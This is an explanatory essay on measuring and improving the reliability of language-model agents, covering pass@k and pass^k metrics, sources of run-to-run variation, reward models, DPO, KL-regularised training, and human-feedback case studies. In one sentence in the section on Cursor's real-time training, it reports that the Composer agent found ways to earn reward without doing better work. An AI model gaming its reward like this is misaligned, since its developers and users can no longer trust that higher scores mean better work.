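# Human feedback and output selection as ways to make language-model agents more reliable

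## What does it mean for an agent to be reliable, and how is that measured?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in software, for example by editing code, running commands, clicking through applications or changing records. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, reads that text, executes the action it specifies and returns the result to the model as an observation. This loop repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final state of the software, and its trajectory is the recorded sequence of actions and observations.

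*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, gives an example from an airline. A customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. The agent calls a tool to look up the reservation, and the harness runs the query and returns the record, which shows a basic economy ticket booked 21 hours ago. The agent's instructions include the airline's policy, which forbids changes to basic economy tickets but allows the agent to cancel them within 24 hours of booking. So the agent offers to cancel the ticket and book a new flight. The customer decides to cancel without rebooking, and the agent calls the cancellation tool, which changes the database.

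A second run of the same task may go differently. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different token early on can lead to a different tool call and a different observation, which changes the probabilities of later tokens. On the second run, the agent might overlook the 24-hour rule and turn the customer away. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, but runs can still differ. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point to rounding in floating-point arithmetic, the number of requests a server handles at once and the order in which the chip schedules its work, all of which can slightly change the probabilities.

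Training on human feedback makes a model more likely to behave in the ways people preferred when they judged examples of its behaviour. Output selection samples several outputs without changing the model and uses only one that passes a check or is preferred. How much either method can improve reliability depends on how the agent's failures are distributed across tasks and runs, which a single success rate does not show.

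### Scoring repeated runs

Suppose that an agent solves a given task with probability p on any one run, and that runs are independent of each other. Three measures in common use are averages over tasks of some function of p:

- pass@1 is the average of p, the probability that a single run succeeds.
- pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the average of p^k, the probability that all k runs succeed.

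When k = 1, all three measures are equal. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Researchers in code generation use pass@k because unit tests can identify a working program among the k attempts, so one success is enough. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for settings such as customer service, where an agent has to handle the same kind of request correctly every time.

Because p can't be observed directly, these quantities have to be estimated from counts of successful runs. If an agent succeeds on c of n runs of a task, the unbiased estimate of p^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. For example, suppose an agent approves a legitimate refund request in three of five runs. Both runs succeeded in three of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is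 0.3. Squaring the observed success rate gives 0.36, and this method overestimates p^2 on average. The estimate of pass@2 is 0.9, because only one of the ten pairs contains two failures.

A fourth measure, outcome consistency, comes from Rabanser and colleagues. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the variance of the yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)^2, and outcome consistency is the average of this value over tasks. The value is 1 both for a task that the agent always solves and for one that it always fails, because it measures repeatability rather than success.

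Two agents can have the same pass@1, or single-run success rate, but differ in how consistently they solve each task. For example, both might have a pass@1 of 50%, but agent A always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B has a 50% chance of solving any given task on each run.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pass@8 | 0.5 | 0.996 |
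| pass^8 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |

Users of Agent A can learn which tasks to give it and do the rest themselves. No tasks are safe to give Agent B in this way, but at least one of eight runs is almost always good. Selecting among samples could therefore greatly improve Agent B's results, provided something can recognise the good run. It could not help Agent A, because Agent A fails the same tasks on every attempt.

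*Beyond pass@1* (2026) (the reliability framework) raises this objection to the 50% time horizon used by the research organisation METR, the task length at which a model's success rate drops to one half. A model can reach that point with a steady strategy, or by succeeding fully on some runs and failing catastrophically on others.

### Variation within a task and between tasks

The total variance of outcomes across all runs of all tasks is the average of p(1 − p), which is the variation within tasks, plus the variance of p, which is the variation between tasks. Both agents have a total variance of 0.25, but it lies entirely between tasks for Agent A and entirely within tasks for Agent B.

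Real agents mix the two, as the first scores on *τ-bench* show. In 2024 the best agent, built on OpenAI's gpt-4o, had a pass@1 of 61.2% on the retail tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks, and its pass^8 in retail fell below 25%. If every retail task had carried the same 61.2% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the agent must have solved a fair number of tasks nearly every time. Some of the variation came from outside the agent. Yao and colleagues ran the agent at temperature zero but had a second language model play the customer at temperature one, so the customer's wording changed from run to run.

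*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured how much scores varied between tasks and across repeated runs of the same task, using an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet model and 87 tasks. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so repetition accounted for a little over a fifth of the total. The score on the median task hardly changed between runs. The variation was concentrated in about a quarter of the tasks, which included many of the agent's successes. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time. Consistency also differed by model: on 50 tasks under identical conditions, the share with varying results ranged from 18% for a GPT Sol model to 46% for Sonnet.

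An average can also stay the same while results on individual tasks change. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate user interfaces, ran GPT-5 mini twice on the same 278 tasks and got a pass rate of 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks switched between pass and fail. Comparing two versions of an agent by their averages would miss such changes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates variability between runs, differences across tasks, and uncertainty in the estimates, which remains large when there are only a few runs.

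Models in 2026 still solve many tasks occasionally that they cannot solve dependably. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on pass@1, at 58.31%, but second on pass^20, at 46.89%, so most of its successes must come from tasks that it solves nearly every time. These pass^20 figures are slightly high because the paper uses a plug-in estimator, which treats each task's observed success rate as its true rate and raises it to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs therefore counts as 0.36, where a strict count would give it zero.

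GPT-6 Astra behaves even more like Agent A in one part of *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work. On a group of tasks labelled C-stop, its pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it solved each task either in all three attempts or in none. On another group, B-divert, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero and repeated the same failures across attempts, so making them more consistent would not help on those tasks.

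### Have newer models become more reliable?

Newer models solve more tasks, and one might expect them to behave more predictably as well. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested this on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with release dates from early 2024 to mid-2026. They took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields and gave them twelve metrics in all:

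- Consistency has four metrics: whether the outcome, the mix of actions, the order of actions and the use of resources repeat across runs.
- Robustness has three: how much accuracy survives tool faults, altered data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability concerns the confidence that an agent states after a run. Calibration asks whether 80% confidence goes with 80% success, discrimination asks whether successes receive higher confidence than failures, and the Brier score combines the two.
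- Safety, in a narrow operational sense, has two: compliance, the share of tasks on which the agent breaks none of the stated rules, and the severity of the breaches that do occur.

The team ran each task five times, using two benchmarks. The 165 questions from GAIA require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other 26 tasks were airline tasks from *τ-bench*. The team excluded 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found mistakes in them, such as wrong answer keys. Those mistakes also cast some doubt on the airline scores from 2024.

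Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose much less, with moderate gains on *τ-bench* and almost none on GAIA. Calibration improved clearly and recent models broke fewer rules, but outcome consistency stayed low. Agents chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to go about a task. Discrimination improved on *τ-bench* but not on GAIA, where models got better at estimating their overall success rate but not at predicting which tasks they would fail. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately train for calibration and safety, though the companies publish too little about their training to confirm it.

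Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a results page that accompanies the study, lists outcome consistency scores between 0.31 and 0.77 for 13 agents. One agent with an accuracy of 32.1% scores 0.69, while another with 78.5% scores 0.50, so the more capable of the two is less consistent. With only five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would score about 0.20 on average rather than zero, which makes 0.31 look worse than it does at first. Accuracy also limits how low the score can go. The top agent, which succeeds on 83.1% of runs, cannot score below 0.44 however its failures are distributed. Outcome consistency is therefore less independent of capability than the study suggests.

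The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. Its two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. Each benchmark had a single harness, and a different harness could produce a different profile. A language model, GPT-4o, judged the rule violations. The team set temperature to zero wherever it could, which may make the agents look more reliable than they would be in a deployment that needs a higher setting for the best accuracy. Reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, so they ran at their providers' defaults. Since the reasoning models in the sample are mostly the newer ones, some of the lack of progress in consistency could come from sampling noise that the older models did not have, and the study does not separate the effect of this noise from differences between the models themselves.

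A more basic objection is that models will become reliable without separate effort once they are capable enough, since an agent that never fails is always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues grant this, but reply that current agents are far from that point, and that until then two agents with equal accuracy can differ in reliability in ways that matter to whoever deploys them. The reply seems right, and the figures for Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra support it. Rabanser and colleagues also concede that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool should not return the same ideas every time, and training for consistency may suppress the exploration through which a model finds better strategies.

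### Why an agent fails at a task it has already solved

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines three possible causes of an agent succeeding at a task on one attempt and failing on another. Sampling is the most obvious, and the other two are ambiguous instructions and unstable plans. A computer-use agent looks at screenshots and issues clicks and keystrokes. The study used OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a system setting. Agent S3, an agent framework running GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) but only about 36% on all ten (pass^10). It solved roughly 42% on some attempts only, and never solved the remaining 22%.

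To remove sampling noise, the team ran three smaller open models at temperature zero, on software whose output does not depend on how many requests the server is handling. Pass^3 rose from 0.125 to 0.180 for OpenCUA and from 0.152 to 0.205 for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 0.222 to 0.166 for the third, a Qwen model. All three still had a lower pass^3 than pass@1, so their runs differed even without sampling noise. Making each agent follow one fixed plan on every run brought Qwen back to about where it had started and added little for the others. The team's explanation is that some randomness helps an agent adapt when the screen is not quite as expected.

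Small changes to the screen can make an agent less reliable. The team altered the wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone, none of which affects whether a task can succeed. Pass^3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 0.612 to 0.557. GPT-5's score also fell, though not by a statistically significant margin, and Kimi K2.5's hardly changed.

Clearer instructions had a larger effect. Many of the tasks can sensibly be read in more than one way. "Make Times New Roman the default font" can refer to the open document or to every future document, and a "note" on a slide can be a comment or a speaker's note. The team had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions to state what the grading script checks, and compared this with two kinds of retry. In a plain retry, an agent was told only that it had failed, and could try again up to five times. In a retry with feedback, a simulated user also explained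 what was wrong.

| pass^3 on OSWorld | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.454 | 0.612 | 0.357 |
| Clarified instructions, one attempt | 0.576 | 0.673 | 0.382 |
| Original instructions, up to five plain retries | 0.557 | 0.668 | 0.496 |
| Original instructions, up to five retries with feedback | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.634 |

For GPT-5 and Claude, a single attempt at a clear instruction did as well as, or slightly better than, up to five retries at a vague one. For Kimi, the retries did much better. Retries with feedback did best for every model.

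Clarification also raised average success, which tempers the result. For GPT-5, pass@1 rose from 0.576 to 0.681, while the gap between pass@1 and pass^3 only shrank from 0.122 to 0.105, so most of the gain came from solving more tasks and little from steadier behaviour on the same ones. For Kimi, the gap widened. The rewritten instructions also drew on the grading script, which real users don't have. Some of the apparent unreliability on OSWorld comes from mismatches between the request and the grader. For example, one task asks for five addresses, but its script accepts exactly three, so the clarified version asks for three.

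Unstable plans account for some of the remaining unreliability. Starting from the clarified instructions, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared each agent's successful and failed runs and used them to write a plan for its next runs. After two rounds, pass^3 had risen from 0.576 to 0.651 for GPT-5 and from 0.382 to 0.424 for Kimi. Claude fell from 0.673 to 0.632 after the first round and recovered to 0.662 after the second. The procedure required knowing for certain which earlier runs had succeeded, so the gains are a best case.

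Randomness in sampling is therefore only one cause of unreliability, and on this evidence not the easiest to fix. Ambiguous requests are a different kind of cause. More attempts help with them only if each attempt is checked against what the user meant. OSWorld's grading script made that check before each retry.

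## How is human judgement collected and used to train an agent?

OSWorld's script can grade a run because someone defined the correct result in advance and wrote a program to check for it. Most requests have no such program, so people have to judge whether an agent handled a complaint properly, or whether the team would want to keep the agent's code change. Developers record these judgements in several forms, and each form limits what a model can learn.

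### Forms of feedback

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task. By imitating it, the model can learn a complete route to the goal, perhaps one it would never have tried. But each demonstration shows only one route. One person might reopen the last closed browser tab by pressing Ctrl+Shift+T and another by using the history menu, and neither recording shows that the other way also works. A demonstration also includes the person's slips, and it gives the agent no practice in recovering from mistakes that only the agent makes. Some behaviour is easy to recognise but too hard for a person to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*).

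In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that this is often much easier than writing an ideal answer, especially for qualities such as tone that have no single correct version. The weakness is that a comparison is only relative, so if both outputs failed, the label records which was less bad but not that both failed.

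Labellers can give a run an absolute rating, such as pass or fail or a score out of five. But they use scales differently, so one person's four may be another's three, and a score for a whole run doesn't show where it went wrong. Step-by-step corrections do show this, because the reviewer goes through the actions, marks the bad ones and may enter what the agent should have done instead. This is slow, and hindsight can distort the reviewer's judgement. Opening the wrong menu looks like an error to a reviewer who knows where the setting is, but if the agent doesn't know, it may be a sensible way to look for it.

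Users also reveal their judgements without being asked. *Feedback by Design* (2026) distinguishes explicit feedback, such as ratings and corrections, from implicit feedback, which comes from behaviour such as clicks, skips and time spent on a page. Implicit feedback is plentiful and comes from people doing real work, but it is easy to misread. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source imitation of a method from the code editor Cursor, counts a code suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user has only turned away to answer a message. An accepted suggestion can be misleading too, because the user may delete it a minute later. Checking whether the code survives or a colleague merges it takes longer but gives better evidence.

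Users' follow-up messages also contain feedback. Someone who replies "no, I meant the other file" has corrected the model without any separate labelling. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined such reactions in two collections of real conversations. Positive reactions tended to go with poor-quality prompts, so the study focused on negative ones, whose wording can show what was wrong with the answer.

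Users rarely rate answers, so Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tested whether mouse movements and gaze could help predict their preferences. They recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and used webcams to track where they looked as they read a model's answers. With this information, a model that predicted the workers' preferences was right 64% of the time, up from 55% with the text alone.

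### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high one. Training takes far more rewards than people could supply by hand, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer and used it to supply the rewards.

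In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and took three to five seconds to pick the better clip. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained to maximise the model's predicted reward. Contractors continued to compare clips during training, which kept the model up to date as the agent's behaviour changed. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The robot tasks took 700 comparisons each, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

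To turn comparisons into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that works much like chess ratings. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores predict that people will split evenly between two outputs. A gap of 1 predicts that they will prefer the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0. Comparisons alone therefore can't establish what score is good enough.

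The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the average over all comparisons of

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.31 if the preferred output scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training reduces this loss by adjusting the scores to bring them closer to the human label. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random. The predicted chance that the contractor prefers the higher-scoring output is then 71% rather than 73% for a gap of 1 point, and it never exceeds 95%. Without this allowance, a few careless clicks on obvious cases would distort the scores.

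Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the approach to general instructions at OpenAI. With 40 contractors, they trained InstructGPT from the language model GPT-3 in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. This took about 33,000 prompts.
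3. The model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the model to raise its scores. This step used no new human labels.

The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. In a preliminary check, people who had contributed no training data favoured it at about the same rate.

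### Trading reward against distance from the starting model

A reward model is accurate only for outputs similar to those that people compared. A model that simply maximised its score could drift towards unusual outputs that the reward model wrongly rates highly. Training therefore maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model, usually the one that has just learned from demonstrations. KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over outputs sampled from π, of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), where π(y) is the probability of output y given the prompt. The number β sets the price of moving away.

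The optimal solution to this objective multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose an agent can handle a request in two ways and initially chooses the better one 20% of the time. If the reward model scores that way 1 point higher, the ideal trained model chooses it 40% of the time with β at 1, 65% with β at 0.5, and over 99.9% with β at 0.1. An output with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Real training only approximates this solution, and PPO approaches it gradually by limiting the size of each update.

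Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the same solution to do without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula expresses the reward in terms of probabilities:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term is the same for both outputs in a comparison, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the remainder into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that applies directly to the language model:

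−log σ(β [log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]).

At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one. With β at 0.1, predicting a 73% preference requires the ratio of their probabilities to grow about 22,000-fold. Because an output's probability is the product of its token probabilities, a change of about 2% per token over 500 tokens is enough.

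DPO is simpler than training with a separate reward model and takes less compute, because it needs no sampling during training. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better. A separate reward model can make better use of scarce data and work better when the Bradley-Terry assumptions are wrong, while DPO is most attractive when the language model can represent the preferences well. A separate reward model can also score new outputs later, so it can be used as a verifier.

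### What makes agents harder to judge than chatbots

A reviewer can usually see a chatbot's whole answer on the page, but judging a web agent's run requires following a long series of screenshots and actions, along with the reasoning the agent gave for each. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls. Christiano's contractors could decide in a few seconds because their clips were short.

The human judgement also arrives late and covers many actions at once. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions to process a refund and gets 19 right, but enters the wrong amount. If the only feedback is that the run failed, training makes all 20 actions less likely, an example of the credit assignment problem. These training errors can average out over many runs, since looking up the order happens in good and bad runs alike, while the wrong amount appears only in bad ones. But this takes many runs, and longer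 tasks require more.

DPO has the same problem. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar loss for comparing whole trajectories. It treats the probability of a trajectory as the product of the probabilities of its actions, so training pushes up the probability of every action in the preferred trajectory with equal weight, whether or not the action helped. Comparisons of single moments give a richer training signal and can be easier to collect, but a single moment may not show whether a software agent's action was right.

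Comparing several runs of the same task helps somewhat. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding agent by sampling a group of runs for each problem and scoring each run against the group's average. If two of eight runs receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful runs count as +0.75 and the others as −0.25. If all eight succeed equally, they all count as zero. Some methods also divide by the group's standard deviation, but Cursor dropped this step because it magnified trivial differences between runs that were equally correct.

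Composer 2 can also work on tasks too long for its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, by summarizing its progress and continuing from the summary. The final reward applies to every token the model produced, including the summaries. Training therefore tends to make a summary that omits something vital less likely, even though no one has labelled it as bad.

People judging an agent's work cannot always see the outcome. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, found that their agent sometimes did everything right in Chrome or VS Code settings but did not click "Save", so the task failed. A labeller who only skims the screenshots could easily miss this. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, gave their annotators access to the websites and to structured text descriptions of the pages for cases where screenshots were not enough. Even this access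 would not help a judge assess a code change whose bug appears a month later.

### How far do labellers agree?

*AgentRewardBench* also measures agreement. Six web-agent researchers labelled 1,302 runs by agents built on four models. For each run, they recorded whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. An agent that buys several products when the user wanted one could fail on side effects even if the right product was among them.

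A second annotator labelled one agent's runs on WebArena, a benchmark that uses copies of common kinds of website. The two annotators agreed 89.3% of the time on whether a run had succeeded. This is a good result, but it comes from experts answering a fairly factual question about one agent on one benchmark. Some agreement also happens by chance. Two annotators who each passed 30% of the runs at random would still agree on 58%.

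If the remaining disagreement came from both annotators making mistakes independently and equally often, each would be wrong on about 6% of runs. Single labels with that error rate make it hard to distinguish an agent that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 1% of the time, because most of the recorded failures could be labelling errors. Lù and colleagues had annotators discuss disputed cases until they reached a clear label, which should reduce the error but takes more expert time.

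Liu and colleagues describe accounting for differences in labellers' care or expertise by multiplying the score gap between two outputs by a reliability factor for each labeller. When the gap is 1, a labeller with a factor of 2 picks the better output 88% of the time, and one with a factor of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. Training can then give more weight to the more reliable labellers.

However, labellers sometimes disagree because their preferences differ, not because any of them made a mistake. Suppose half the labellers want an agent to ask before every purchase and the other half find this annoying. A single reward model trained on all their judgements will score asking and not asking about equally, even though no labeller is indifferent. A product's makers have to decide whose preferences should count. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of their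 contractors and researchers, not human values in general.

### Training on demonstrations: OpenCUA

OpenCUA, one of the open models in the OSWorld experiments described earlier, learned largely from human demonstrations. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to install software on their own computers that recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard while they worked. The resulting dataset, AgentNet, has 22,625 tasks across Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging 18.6 steps each. The team checked every task by hand and graded it on goal clarity, diversity and complexity.

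A recording can contain thousands of small mouse and keyboard events, so software condensed them into clicks, drags and typed text. It then matched each action with a screenshot from just before it. For clicks, the screenshot had to come from before the mouse began to move. Otherwise the pointer would already be on the correct button, and the model could learn to click wherever the pointer was.

A model trained only to imitate these actions, using about 27,000 trajectories, solved just 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. The recordings showed what people did but not why, so the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out reasoning for each step. Claude also compared the screen before and after each action to find mistakes. The team did not train the model to imitate the mistaken steps, but the reasoning for later steps could refer back to them, so the model saw examples of a person noticing and fixing an error.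 The team therefore did not require annotators to perform every task perfectly.

With the reasoning added, increasing the training data from 7,000 Ubuntu demonstrations to 27,000 from Ubuntu, Windows and macOS raised a small model's success rate on OSWorld from 9.8% to 18.5%, even though OSWorld runs on Ubuntu and most of the extra data came from the other two systems. The largest version, OpenCUA-72B, reached 45.0% on a corrected edition of OSWorld, compared with 5.0% for the model it started from. This 40-point gain cannot be attributed to the human demonstrations alone, because the training data also included Claude's reasoning, general text and images, and 8,000 runs generated by an agent that used OpenAI's o3 model.

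### Training on user reactions: Cursor

Cursor has trained two of its products on how users react to them. The simpler one is Tab, which predicts a developer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Each suggestion is a single action that the user accepts or rejects almost at once, so Tab is not a full agent and largely avoids the credit assignment problem.

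*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. This is positive only when p is above 0.25, so the model learns when to show nothing as well as what to suggest. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further ones.

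The training method, policy gradient, makes each action more or less likely in proportion to its reward. It works properly only on actions sampled from the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version reflect what that version tended to do. Cursor therefore released a new version to users and collected fresh reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came mostly from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

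In March 2026 Cursor reported a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

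The gains are small for so much data. Jackson and colleagues explain that the signal is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. They give no margins of error. Part of the reward came from the agent's edits, so the first figure may be close to what the training directly encouraged. Composer also found some ways to earn reward without doing better work. Feedback will become rarer as agents take on longer tasks in the background, but Jackson and colleagues expect each judgement to be clearer because users will be judging a finished result rather than a single edit.

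### Human preferences and automatic tests

Most of Composer's training does not use live reactions. Jackson and colleagues describe simulated coding environments as the main way to train such models. The agent attempts a problem in the environment and receives a reward based on its solution, without a person judging each run. When the reward comes from a program that checks the result, researchers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The source of the reward differs from training on human preferences, but the update methods are much the same, and some systems, such as Composer 2, also keep the KL penalty.

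Automatic checks can grade any number of runs and give the same answer every time. They are spreading beyond coding. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) brings together over 30,000 automatically checked tasks for agents that operate desktops, browsers and phones. The platform uses the same harness for reinforcement learning, training on demonstrations and evaluation, so training conditions match test conditions.

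But a check covers only what its author thought of. In *AgentRewardBench*, the benchmarks' own rules counted as successful just 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. Training on checks like these would often penalise an agent for succeeding in an unexpected way. Tests of whether code works also leave out much of what developers care about, such as readability and clear communication.

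Cursor deals with this by adding rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Its researchers watched the model during training and added new rewards when they saw problems, such as the model leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments. The human judgement here comes from a few people who design the reward rather than from thousands of labelled comparisons.

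A coding agent's overall success rate is weak evidence about the value of human preference data, since most of the improvement may come from automatic rewards. Cursor's A/B test is more informative because it started with a model already trained with automatic rewards and measured what user reactions added.

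## Does training on human feedback make an agent's behaviour more consistent?

Cursor's A/B test showed that users kept slightly more of the agent's edits on average across many different requests. It did not test whether the agent would handle the same request the same way twice. Mathematically, training against a reward model concentrates probability on fewer outputs, so the agent should produce the same output more often, though not necessarily the right one.

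### How training narrows behaviour

Ideal training multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Here r is the output's reward, and β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund, and the agent looks up the order with probability 0.5, issues the refund immediately with probability 0.3, and refuses with probability 0.2. Only looking up the order is right. Let β be 0.5, and let the reward model give 1 to the action that labellers preferred and 0 to the other two. Training then multiplies the preferred action's probability by e^2, about 7.39, before rescaling. If labellers preferred the lookup, its 0.5 becomes 3.69, while the other actions stay at 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing by the total, 4.19, gives the lookup a probability of 0.88.

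But labellers might have preferred the immediate refund, perhaps because it looked quicker and friendlier in the transcript. In that case the refund rises to 0.76 and the lookup falls to 0.17.

| | Before training | Labellers preferred the lookup | Labellers preferred the immediate refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order (right) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Refund immediately | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
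| Refuse | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Chance that two runs take the same action | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Chance that eight runs all take the right action | 0.004 | 0.36 | below 0.001 |

Training on either correct or mistaken preferences makes two runs more likely to match, so an agent can become more consistent without becoming more correct. Training on a mistaken preference can turn an agent that sometimes fails into one that nearly always fails. Princeton's outcome consistency score would rise from 0 to 0.58 with correct preferences and to 0.43 with mistaken ones.

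The size of the effect depends heavily on β. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out that a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. With β at 0.001, their example of a weak penalty, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the ratio between two outputs' probabilities by about 22,000. Outputs with equal rewards keep their original ratio. In the refund example, the two wrong actions stay at three to two when training favours the lookup. Two right actions with equal rewards would also keep their ratio, so an unusual but valid way of doing a task stays rare compared with the usual way.

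Two papers disagree about whether the KL penalty prevents this narrowing. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every action that starts with a nonzero probability still has one at the optimum, and concludes that the model can't collapse onto a single action. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts but doesn't remove. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can be too small to matter. If labellers preferred the immediate refund and β were 0.1, the agent would look up the order about once in 13,000 attempts.

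The formula also covers only the model's own output. Training can't stop customers from wording their requests differently, and an agent that always interprets an ambiguous request the same way will fail every user who meant something else.

### Is this the same as lowering the temperature?

Lowering the sampling temperature also narrows behaviour, and it requires no training. For a choice between single tokens, a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If each action in the refund example were one token, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of looking up the order from 0.50 to 0.66 and lower that of an immediate refund from 0.30 to 0.24. At a temperature of zero, the agent would always look up the order.

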